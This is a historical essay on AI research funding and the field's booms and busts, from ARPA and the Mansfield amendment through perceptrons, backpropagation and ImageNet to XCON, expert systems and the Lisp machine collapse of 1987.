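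Large-scale support returned under another name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which covered expert systems and related work. The research council held a meeting on these systems in September 1982 and accepted its findings, which became part of the Alvey program, a national effort in information technology. The name echoed Lighthill's observation that programs succeed when people give them a lot of knowledge about a subject.

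### ARPA's informal funding

American AI depended on the military more than British AI did. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA, set up an office for computing research in 1962 and paid for most of the country's AI work from then on. It favored a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University.

ARPA's managers gave money to people they trusted. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the agency supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a lot of money, returned there to run the project he had funded, and later went back to ARPA for a second term.

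That project, MAC, developed ways for many people to share one computer. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts its budget at $2.3 million a year. About a third of that, nearly $800,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives.

This style of funding also produced computer graphics, time-sharing and the beginnings of the internet, but it can easily look like favoritism. Haigh calls AI's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War's money to their own obsessions. It also left AI researchers with no contract or review process to protect them when a new manager wanted something different.

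Lawrence Roberts became head of the computing office in 1969 and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line. The Pentagon and Congress could now see the spending and ask what they were getting for it. Researchers began to feel constrained. The National Research Council agrees that to some extent they were, but adds that the money going to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". Demand for interim reports and tangible results did increase.

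### The Mansfield amendment

During the Vietnam War, critics in Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Congress responded with a law called the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. Histories of AI often treat it as the start of the American cuts, but they disagree about when it passed. Haigh dates both the law and the renaming of ARPA to DARPA to 1973.

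Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121*, dated November 19, 1969, barred spending funds authorized by the act on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". ARPA's name change came later and is usually dated to 1972. The section doesn't mention ARPA or AI. It covered research across the armed forces and defense agencies, for which the act authorized about $7.2 billion, but it applied only to fiscal year 1970. Any longer effect depended on later laws and on how cautious officials became.

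The law came more than three years before Lighthill's report, and ARPA started one of its most ambitious AI programs in between. Dating the law, ARPA's new name and the report all to 1973 makes them look like a single blow that ended the good years.

The National Research Council credits Lighthill's report with some influence in the United States. The report prompted questions about American funding, and the Defense Department set up a panel, which included some leading AI researchers, to assess ARPA's program. The panel shared some of Lighthill's doubts. Funding then shifted from robotics to research with a defined military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from Stanford University. SRI had committed heavily to robotics and had built a well-known mobile robot called Shakey.

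Haigh is more doubtful that one British report could have caused an international collapse. The law and Roberts's reforms were already pushing ARPA toward applied work, so it would probably have become more demanding anyway. Lighthill's report may have affected which projects lost funding.

### The Speech Understanding Research program

Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. He wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Licklider and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, proposed an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

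ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, roughly four times what AI had received annually through Project MAC. Five main groups took part: Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, System Development Corporation and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Roberts intended to follow this with another five-year project.

At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). SRI and System Development Corporation had built a system together, but nobody tested it. Harpy came closest to the target and, according to the National Research Council, may have exceeded it. ARPA's research managers were among those who thought the program had failed.

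The two sides could disagree because the program had begun without a full agreement on how to test the systems. Two systems with the same 1,000-word vocabulary can be given tasks of very different difficulty. If any of the 1,000 words can come next at each point in a sentence, a five-word sentence has a quadrillion possible forms. If the rules of the task allow only 30 words at each point, it has about 24 million. A score therefore means little unless everyone has agreed on the sentences, the speakers and what counts as understanding.

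ARPA ended the speech program without funding the second five years. This was one of the clearest cuts of the decade, because researchers lost the prospect of $3 million a year. When the agency resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

Technical work continued, partly with corporate money. James and Janet Baker had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon during the program. They used statistics, such as how likely one word is to follow another, while most other groups tried to give the computer rules of English and information about the speaker. The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975 and built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode a single sentence.

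In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which later received contracts from DARPA. Its 1997 dictation program recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words on a personal computer. Roberts's original goal was therefore achievable, but it took about 26 years instead of the ten he had planned for. The 1976 demonstrations alone would have given a sponsor little reason to expect this result.

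### Whether there was a first AI winter

People who worked at the leading American laboratories remember the 1970s as a time of tighter control and less freedom. Haigh points out that their memories have shaped the field's history. They were still influential at the 1977 international conference, where at least six of the nine invited papers came from the founders of AI or people they had trained.

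His evidence comes from much further down the hierarchy, from the membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group. In Communications of the ACM, he reports that the group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It therefore grew by more than 20% a year during what were supposed to be the worst years of the winter. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in 11 of its members belonged to the AI group.

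Haigh also finds that books used the term "artificial intelligence" more and more often through the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, when military money was plentiful, so public interest and government funding evidently did not rise and fall together.

This makes it hard to argue that interest in AI collapsed, at least in the United States. It doesn't show what happened to funding, since people could join the group without a grant.

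Membership can grow even when money is short. If total funding had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978 while membership rose from 1,241 to 3,500, the amount per member would have fallen by about 65%. American prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so a budget that stayed the same in dollars would also have bought about a third less. Researchers could have found grants much harder to get even if no agency cut its budget. These calculations are only illustrative, since members of the group were not all competing for grants.

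The available funding figures are too scattered to form a series for the decade. AI's share of Project MAC was nearly $800,000 a year in the 1960s, and speech research received $3 million a year from 1971. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research totaled $56.6 million in 1984, excluding the large military program that had just begun. That is far more than the earlier figures, but it covers many more projects, and spending could have fallen in the mid-1970s and recovered before 1984.

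The best evidence on this point is the National Research Council's statement that funding for the three leading universities hardly fell. The Council relied heavily on published accounts and interviews with the heads of AI laboratories, who had good reason to stress the cuts, so these sources are unlikely to have hidden a collapse.

In the United States, robotics and speech research lost support and ARPA attached more conditions to its money, but interest in AI grew and the main laboratories kept most of their funding. On present evidence, "winter" is the wrong word for this period there. The word fits Britain better, because confidence in the field fell for almost a decade and no major new effort began until 1982. A yearly record of the SRC's AI grants would show how much funding fell along with the field's reputation.

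## Neural networks, abandoned twice and revived

Most researchers gave up on neural networks in the second half of the 1960s, and this branch of AI almost disappeared in the 1970s, even as membership of the AI interest group nearly tripled. Neural networks came back in the mid-1980s, fell out of favor again in the late 1990s, and became the dominant approach in AI after 2012. In both slumps, money and people moved to rival methods, so the slumps don't coincide with those of AI as a whole.

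### The perceptron and its learning rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on the *perceptron* in 1958. It was a neural network that learned to sort images into classes. Rosenblatt's team built a machine, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. This description of the machine comes from Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

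The connections from the sensors to the association units were fixed. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs could change. Because these adjustable connections formed one layer, people now call the machine a single-layer network.

An output unit multiplies each signal it receives (x) by the weight of that connection (w), adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold (θ):

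output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise

The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only after a mistake. If the unit gave 0 when it should have given 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit gave 1 when it should have given 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means giving 1 if at least one input is 1. It starts with every number at zero and sees the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) over and over. It makes four mistakes:

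| Input | Right answer | Unit's answer | New w₁ | New w₂ | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth correction it gets every case right. Nobody told it what the weights should be.

Rosenblatt claimed that this always works eventually if some set of weights solves the task. Marvin Minsky of MIT, Rosenblatt's schoolmate at the Bronx High School of Science, didn't believe the claim at first, but it turned out to be a theorem. Minsky then began to worry about tasks for which no such weights exist.

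### The promises of 1958

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded the project and presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, Rosenblatt himself made a similar claim about conscious brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line. A few days later the Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", reproduced in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

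The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. It classified squares as being on the left or the right, and was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. The perceptron treated two images as similar if they covered mostly the same sensors, so a square on the left and a square on the right had nothing in common.

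Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Yet he himself wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. His 1962 book was more cautious. It lists 15 unsolved problems, and he considered telling a figure from its background one of the most baffling. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, defended the publicity, arguing that a government agency needs it to keep public support.

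### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

"Exclusive-or" is the task of giving 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It looks hardly different from "or", but no single-layer unit that receives only those two inputs can do it. The weights and threshold would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| (1,0) | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| (0,1) | 1 | w₂ > θ |
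| (1,1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. The fourth condition requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and the learning rule would keep correcting the weights forever.

On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square. A single-layer unit can only separate them with one straight line, and no straight line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other.

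Adding one *hidden unit* between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the two direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit gets all four cases right. For (1,1), its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't fire.

Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks years before 1969. Olazaran found the exclusive-or example in a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, who also warned that the share of functions a single layer can compute shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. A single layer can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, or about 3%. Hawkins knew that more layers would remove the limit, but nobody had a general way to train them. When a network with hidden units made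 a mistake, the learning rule gave no way to tell which hidden unit had caused it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert spent years on the mathematics and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rosenblatt's association units complicated the analysis, because a unit that receives both inputs can do what the hidden unit does. They therefore asked how many sensors an association unit must be connected to.

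To compute *parity*, which means deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, at least one association unit must be connected to every sensor. Exclusive-or is parity with two sensors. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed 400 connections, ten times the maximum. Such a machine would no longer be combining many small, local observations, which was supposed to be its strength.

They also studied *connectedness*, or whether the lit sensors form a single figure. Suppose a long figure is in two separate pieces, and no association unit receives input from both ends. A change at the left end would join the pieces, so it must raise the output unit's total above the threshold. The same is true of a change at the right end alone. Making both changes separates the pieces again, but the two increases add up, so the total is even higher and the machine wrongly reports one figure. It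 fails at exclusive-or for the same reason.

An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. For example, it can erase one figure point by point and then check whether anything is left.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't do these things at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns that readers could hardly tell apart by looking. His reply is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human sight, but it is less useful to a sponsor who wants a working machine.

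Block's better argument was that the single-layer machine had only ever been a "temporary handhold". Minsky and Papert offered no proof that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile. They called this an "intuitive judgement" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

### How far the book caused the decline

Olazaran found through interviews that two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared. The usual account is that the book ended research in the field. Minsky gave that account himself in 1981, saying that the book had stopped thousands of papers and that ten years then passed without another significant one.

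Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own single-layer machine and learning rule. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more layers and never succeeded. In the mid-1960s he turned to antennas that learn to ignore interference, where the same rule worked well with what was effectively a single neuron. Engineers later used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines and in modems.

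The second group was at the Stanford Research Institute, where money for a neural network machine called Minos ran out around 1966. The researchers hired one of Minsky's students to teach them Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build Shakey, the robot that later lost its military funding.

Rosenblatt carried on, but Marvin Denicoff of ONR remembered that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. ONR's grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt got none of the larger sums because he wasn't offering a big practical payoff.

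Another colleague, Richard O'Brien of Cornell, gave a different account at a memorial after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment of 1969. Some of those grants may have had nothing to do with perceptrons, since Rosenblatt was also running experiments on memory in rats. On either account, the book did not cut off his funding.

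This doesn't fully clear Minsky and Papert. Minsky had been making the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. Both men said competition for money was part of their motive, and Papert admitted that "some hostility" was part of the energy behind the work. The book then made it harder for neural networks to come back. As Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, the leading AI textbook of 1977 never mentioned neural networks, and its 1983 rival dismissed them in two sentences.

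In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a proof against neural networks in general because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed it to look like the only serious approach. Papert used Snow White to illustrate the gap between what the book proved and what people believed it proved. In his version of the story, which appears in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, the heart shown to the world as evidence of her death came from a pig.

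The sociological account is convincing about networks with several layers, because the critics had only an opinion about them. It is less convincing about why researchers left. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had spent years working on how to train these multilayer networks, and they gave up before anyone published a judgment on the problem.

### Backpropagation

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*. This method calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to a mistake, including the weights that lead to hidden units.

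It needs units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. With a jump, a small change in a weight usually has no effect at all, so it gives no hint about which way to go. With a smooth curve, every small change makes the error slightly larger or smaller. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run an example through the network and record what every unit does.
2. Compare the output with the right answer to get the error, E.
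3. Work backward from the output, calculating for each weight how fast E would change if that weight changed.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces E.

The third step uses the chain rule from calculus. If a weight w affects a hidden unit h, which affects the output y, then:

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the network's error by multiplying a chain of terms, each of which is the effect of one quantity on the next. It can reuse the terms near the output for all the weights further back. A small network trained this way can learn the hidden unit it needs to compute exclusive-or.

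Paul Werbos had already described how to apply the mathematics of backpropagation to neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis, when few people were paying attention to them. The thesis provided a counterexample to Minsky and Papert's judgment, made about five years earlier, that adding more layers would be sterile, but it took researchers another 12 years to notice.

### The second loss of standing

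Backpropagation produced useful systems, such as the handwritten-digit reader that Yann LeCun and his colleagues built at Bell Laboratories, which banks used on checks. But it worked poorly on networks with many layers. For each layer, the chain rule multiplies the signal by another term, which includes the slope of the smooth curve that most people used. That slope was never more than 1/4. After ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analyzed this problem in 1991.

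Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Laboratories, published a rival method, the *support vector machine*, in its standard form in 1995. Like a perceptron, it separates two classes with a flat boundary, but it first adds combinations of the inputs as extra inputs. With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, for example, a flat boundary can separate the answers to exclusive-or. Training a support vector machine always finds the single best solution, whereas a neural network might settle on different weights each time it is trained.

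A support vector machine slightly outperformed LeCun's neural network on a standard test of handwritten digits, misclassifying 0.56% of them in 2002 compared with the network's 0.8% in 1998. A neural network at Microsoft retook the lead the next year with 0.4%. Neural networks still stayed out of favor, partly because many researchers preferred methods they could analyze mathematically and the broader field was moving toward statistics. In 2011 Judea Pearl won the Turing Award for rebuilding AI on statistical reasoning.

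The second decline was milder than the first. A 1996 textbook still counted neural networks among the three main approaches to AI, according to Communications of the ACM, and much of the work continued under names such as machine learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland worked on neural networks throughout the decline. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small program under Hinton in Toronto, which brought him together with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others. In 2006 Hinton's group showed that it could train deep networks by pretraining them one layer at a time.

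### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues took from the internet and paid people online to label. From 2010 it was the basis of a yearly competition. Programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph. The score was the share of new photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

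| Year | Winner's error rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features and support vector machines |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features and support vector machines |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012. The next best team had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. The Toronto team had used some extra photographs, but without them its error rate was still only 16.4%. Within a few years nearly everyone working on image recognition had switched to neural networks.

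### Data, computing power or better methods

The winning program, later known as AlexNet, descended from the network LeCun trained to read digits in 1989. Both used backpropagation and looked for the same small patterns all over an image. The largest difference was scale. LeCun's network had about 10,000 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 digits, while AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs.

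Training AlexNet took roughly 500 quadrillion arithmetic operations, which two video game graphics cards completed in less than a week. A late-1990s workstation doing 500 million operations a second would have needed about 32 years. Rosenblatt's IBM 704, at about 12,000 a second, would have needed more than a million years. Special hardware might not have helped him. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues, without giving prices, that early circuits for neural networks would have been too expensive because they needed so much silicon, while an ordinary computer uses one small arithmetic unit for everything.

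A 2010 experiment gave direct evidence that scale was enough for some tasks. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory used a graphics card to train a plain multilayer network with old-fashioned backpropagation on many distorted copies of the training digits. Its error rate was 0.35%, better than any published result at the time.

Better methods mattered too. AlexNet's units computed their outputs with a simpler function that doesn't flatten out for large inputs, which made training six times faster in one test. The team also switched off random units during training to keep the network from memorizing its examples. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and applied modern training methods without adding data or making the network larger, which cut its error rate from about 4% to 1.6%. Better methods could therefore have made the network much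 more accurate even in 1989, but they would not have enabled it to recognize photographs.

In the 1960s, the bigger machine Rosenblatt wanted would not have solved his problem, because a single-layer perceptron of any size would still have needed an association unit connected to every sensor to compute parity. Yovits thought the bigger machine would have been pointless, and he was probably right. Rosenblatt mainly lacked a training method, and even with one he would still have lacked the data and computing power.

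Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute still expected neural networks to be useful some day, but thought his group had gone about as far as it could. Minsky and Papert saw the same lack of progress and concluded that the approach itself was at fault. One way to find out whether it was would have been to train ever larger networks on more examples and see whether the errors kept falling, as researchers later did to measure scaling laws. In the 1990s, nobody had enough labeled examples or a fast enough computer to try this for most tasks.

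Sponsors could not judge a project by its researchers' confidence. Denicoff had heard scientists in many fields say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Some may have been right, but he could not tell which.

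## The expert systems boom and the collapse of the Lisp machine market

While neural networks were out of favor, large companies began to buy expert systems, the rule-based programs shown at the 1984 conference. A company could watch a program do a job its own staff did and calculate the savings, rather than rely on a researcher's confidence. The owner of XCON, the most famous system, said it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But one researcher later traced a set of commercial systems and found that most fell out of use within about five years. The market for Lisp machines, the specialized computers built to run such programs, collapsed in 1987.

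### How an expert system works

Besides its if-then rules, an expert system has a list of facts about the case at hand and an *inference engine*, the program that applies the rules to the facts. Suppose a computer manufacturer uses three rules to check customers' orders. In this example, a controller is a circuit board that connects a disk drive to the rest of the computer.

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
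2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet, but other parts already fill the cabinet. The engine compares every rule's conditions with the facts. Only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. Now only rule 3 applies, so it adds a second cabinet. That makes rule 2 apply, and the controller goes into the new cabinet. No rule applies after that, so the engine stops, having used the rules in an order (1, 3, 2) that no programmer had specified.

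The engine contains no knowledge of disk drives, so it can work with rules about any subject. Stanford researchers took the engine out of Mycin, their program for diagnosing blood infections, and called it Emycin. Other people could then load it with rules from their own fields. Several startups sold similar tools.

According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, a *knowledge engineer* interviewed specialists, drafted the system's rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

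Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrast programs built on specialists' rules with programs that reason from first principles. Those that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them. A commercial expert system therefore had little means of handling a case its rules didn't cover. The three-rule program, for example, can't work out whether a new kind of drive needs a controller, because it contains no information about what a controller is for.

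### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780, the first model XCON handled, had about 90 components, chosen from 420. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew up instructions for assembling the machine. This work was a bottleneck, and DEC had tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary programs.

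John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later spoke on the 1984 panel, began work on the problem in December 1978. According to *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, he spent several days learning the task and then studied two manuals. In about three months of work, he built a 250-rule prototype that could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

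DEC then had six experts check the program's results on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, ten of which concerned details too fine for the human editors to work out. DEC's factories started using the program in January 1980. That June, *R1* (McDermott, 1980) described a version with 772 rules. Haigh's figure of 480 rules at first release counts only the rules about configuration. The others held more general knowledge that the program needed to apply the configuration rules.

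| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of the language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other computers |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of use |

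DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated the claim. DEC had a reason to overstate the savings, since it sold computers to people who wanted to build similar programs.

DEC needed a growing staff to achieve these savings. In 1980 it planned a group of 12 to look after XCON, and those who changed its rules needed about three months to learn the programming language. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, 59 technical employees were maintaining the company's expert systems. Assuming each cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million, or about 15% of the claimed savings. The savings would still have exceeded this cost even if DEC had exaggerated them several times over.

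Few companies had a problem as suitable as DEC's. The problem arose with every order, an expert could usually see the right answer, and mistakes were expensive. McDermott was also lucky. He and DEC nearly began with an older computer family, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

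### Why the rules became harder to maintain

DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test. But between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The reports fell about evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes made when entering the order, and false alarms. The first three were faults in XCON, so it got about 24% of orders wrong.

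That is close to the rate in the test, where the 12 mistakes also affected at most 24% of the 50 orders. DEC had corrected those 12, so the faults that turned up in 1980 must have been largely new. McDermott explained that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The orders were also getting larger, which would have made mistakes more likely.

XCON often gave no warning when it lacked a rule it needed. It treated a subtask as finished when none of its rules applied, even if that was because the necessary rule didn't exist. DEC therefore made a former technical editor the program's "supervisor" to check its diagrams.

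A change in the product can cause the same trouble in the three-rule program. Suppose the manufacturer introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still applies, so the program orders an unnecessary controller. If the cabinet is full, rule 3 then orders another cabinet to hold it. The computer works, but the customer pays for two useless parts and the program reports no error.

A programmer can easily correct this by adding an exception to rule 1. With thousands of rules, though, it is hard to know what else depends on the one being changed. On average, any of three other rules could run directly before a given XCON rule, and any of three directly after it. A new rule could also displace an old one that nobody had changed, because when two rules applied and one matched everything the other did and more, the engine chose the more specific one.

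The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

- 772 rules make about 298,000 pairs.
- 6,200 rules make about 19.2 million pairs.

The number of rules grew eightfold, and the number of pairs of rules grew about 65-fold. Most pairs never affect each other, and McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask partly so that each rule didn't have to check the surrounding circumstances. But anyone changing a rule had to know which pairs did affect each other.

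The users also kept changing the task. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and DEC had originally wanted XCON to add the missing parts. But the factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so XCON had to configure these orders a second time without the added parts, which took about 50 new rules. Customers' special instructions took another 100, planning the layout of the computer room another 100, and corrections another 100. Together, these rules account for XCON's growth from 500 rules to 850 in the second half of 1980.

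*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of XCON's rules were changing every year. At 6,200 rules, that is roughly 12 changes every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language, RIME. McDermott and three colleagues had already rewritten the program in 1980, cutting it by a third in about four person-months, partly by merging redundant rules, but it then grew enough to need another rewrite.

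Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's maintainers took a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A company that bought an expert system tool to relieve a shortage of specialists could easily end up short of people to maintain the system.

### How many systems stayed in use

The best evidence on whether commercial expert systems stayed in use comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which tracked down by telephone a subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalog. Most of them fell into disuse or were dropped between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

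A survival rate of one third is poor for a technology that was supposed to preserve scarce expertise. But companies also abandon plenty of ordinary software, so a fair judgment would require the survival rate of conventional programs from the same years. The sales figures are easier to judge. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but Gill says the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller.

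*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favorable picture. It found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. But companies rarely write articles about systems that failed, and an article about a working system doesn't show that it was still running five years later. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports that when researchers asked British organizations directly, they found very little use of the technology, often only in routine roles.

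In the survey of 440 systems, 97% of the articles had appeared since 1986. Articles come out after the work they describe, but companies were evidently still putting systems into service, or at least writing about them, while the firms that sold the tools were losing money.

### What a Lisp machine did

Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, stores both data and programs as lists. A list can grow or shrink while the program runs, which suits problems whose size isn't known in advance. However, the computer has to keep finding memory for new items and reclaiming memory the program no longer needs. The reclaiming is called *garbage collection*.

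The PDP-10, the AI laboratories' usual computer, could not address enough memory for large expert systems. Each item in a Lisp list needed two addresses, one for its contents and one for the next item, and the machine packed both into a single 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each address, so a program could refer to only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, memory locations. Many people also shared each PDP-10, which slowed its responses.

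Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory, including Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, designed a single-user computer with circuits made for Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, a study by MIT students Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that a short program took 576 bits of memory on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine.

Later Lisp machines attached a tag to each piece of data to show whether it was, say, a number or a list. When a program added two values, the hardware could check their tags without extra instructions. The machines also helped with garbage collection, and they let a programmer pause a running program, correct it and resume, which was a great advantage when nobody could write down the right rules at the start.

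Twenty-one people, most of them from the MIT laboratory, founded Symbolics in 1980 to sell Lisp machines. Greenblatt started a rival, Lisp Machines Inc. Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market, but in May 1986 the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a trade newsletter's estimate that Symbolics had five times the market share of its largest competitor. The newsletter forecast that the industry would reach $1 billion by 1990.

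### The break in 1987

Symbolics' revenue peaked in fiscal 1986, as the figures from Graylin and colleagues show.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45% in two years, and the company lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987. It lost another $19.9 million on revenue of $47.8 million in the six months to January 3, 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell*. Layoffs, selling off inventory and other restructuring accounted for $13.5 million of that loss. In January 1988, the company announced that it would lay off about 10% of its 730 employees.

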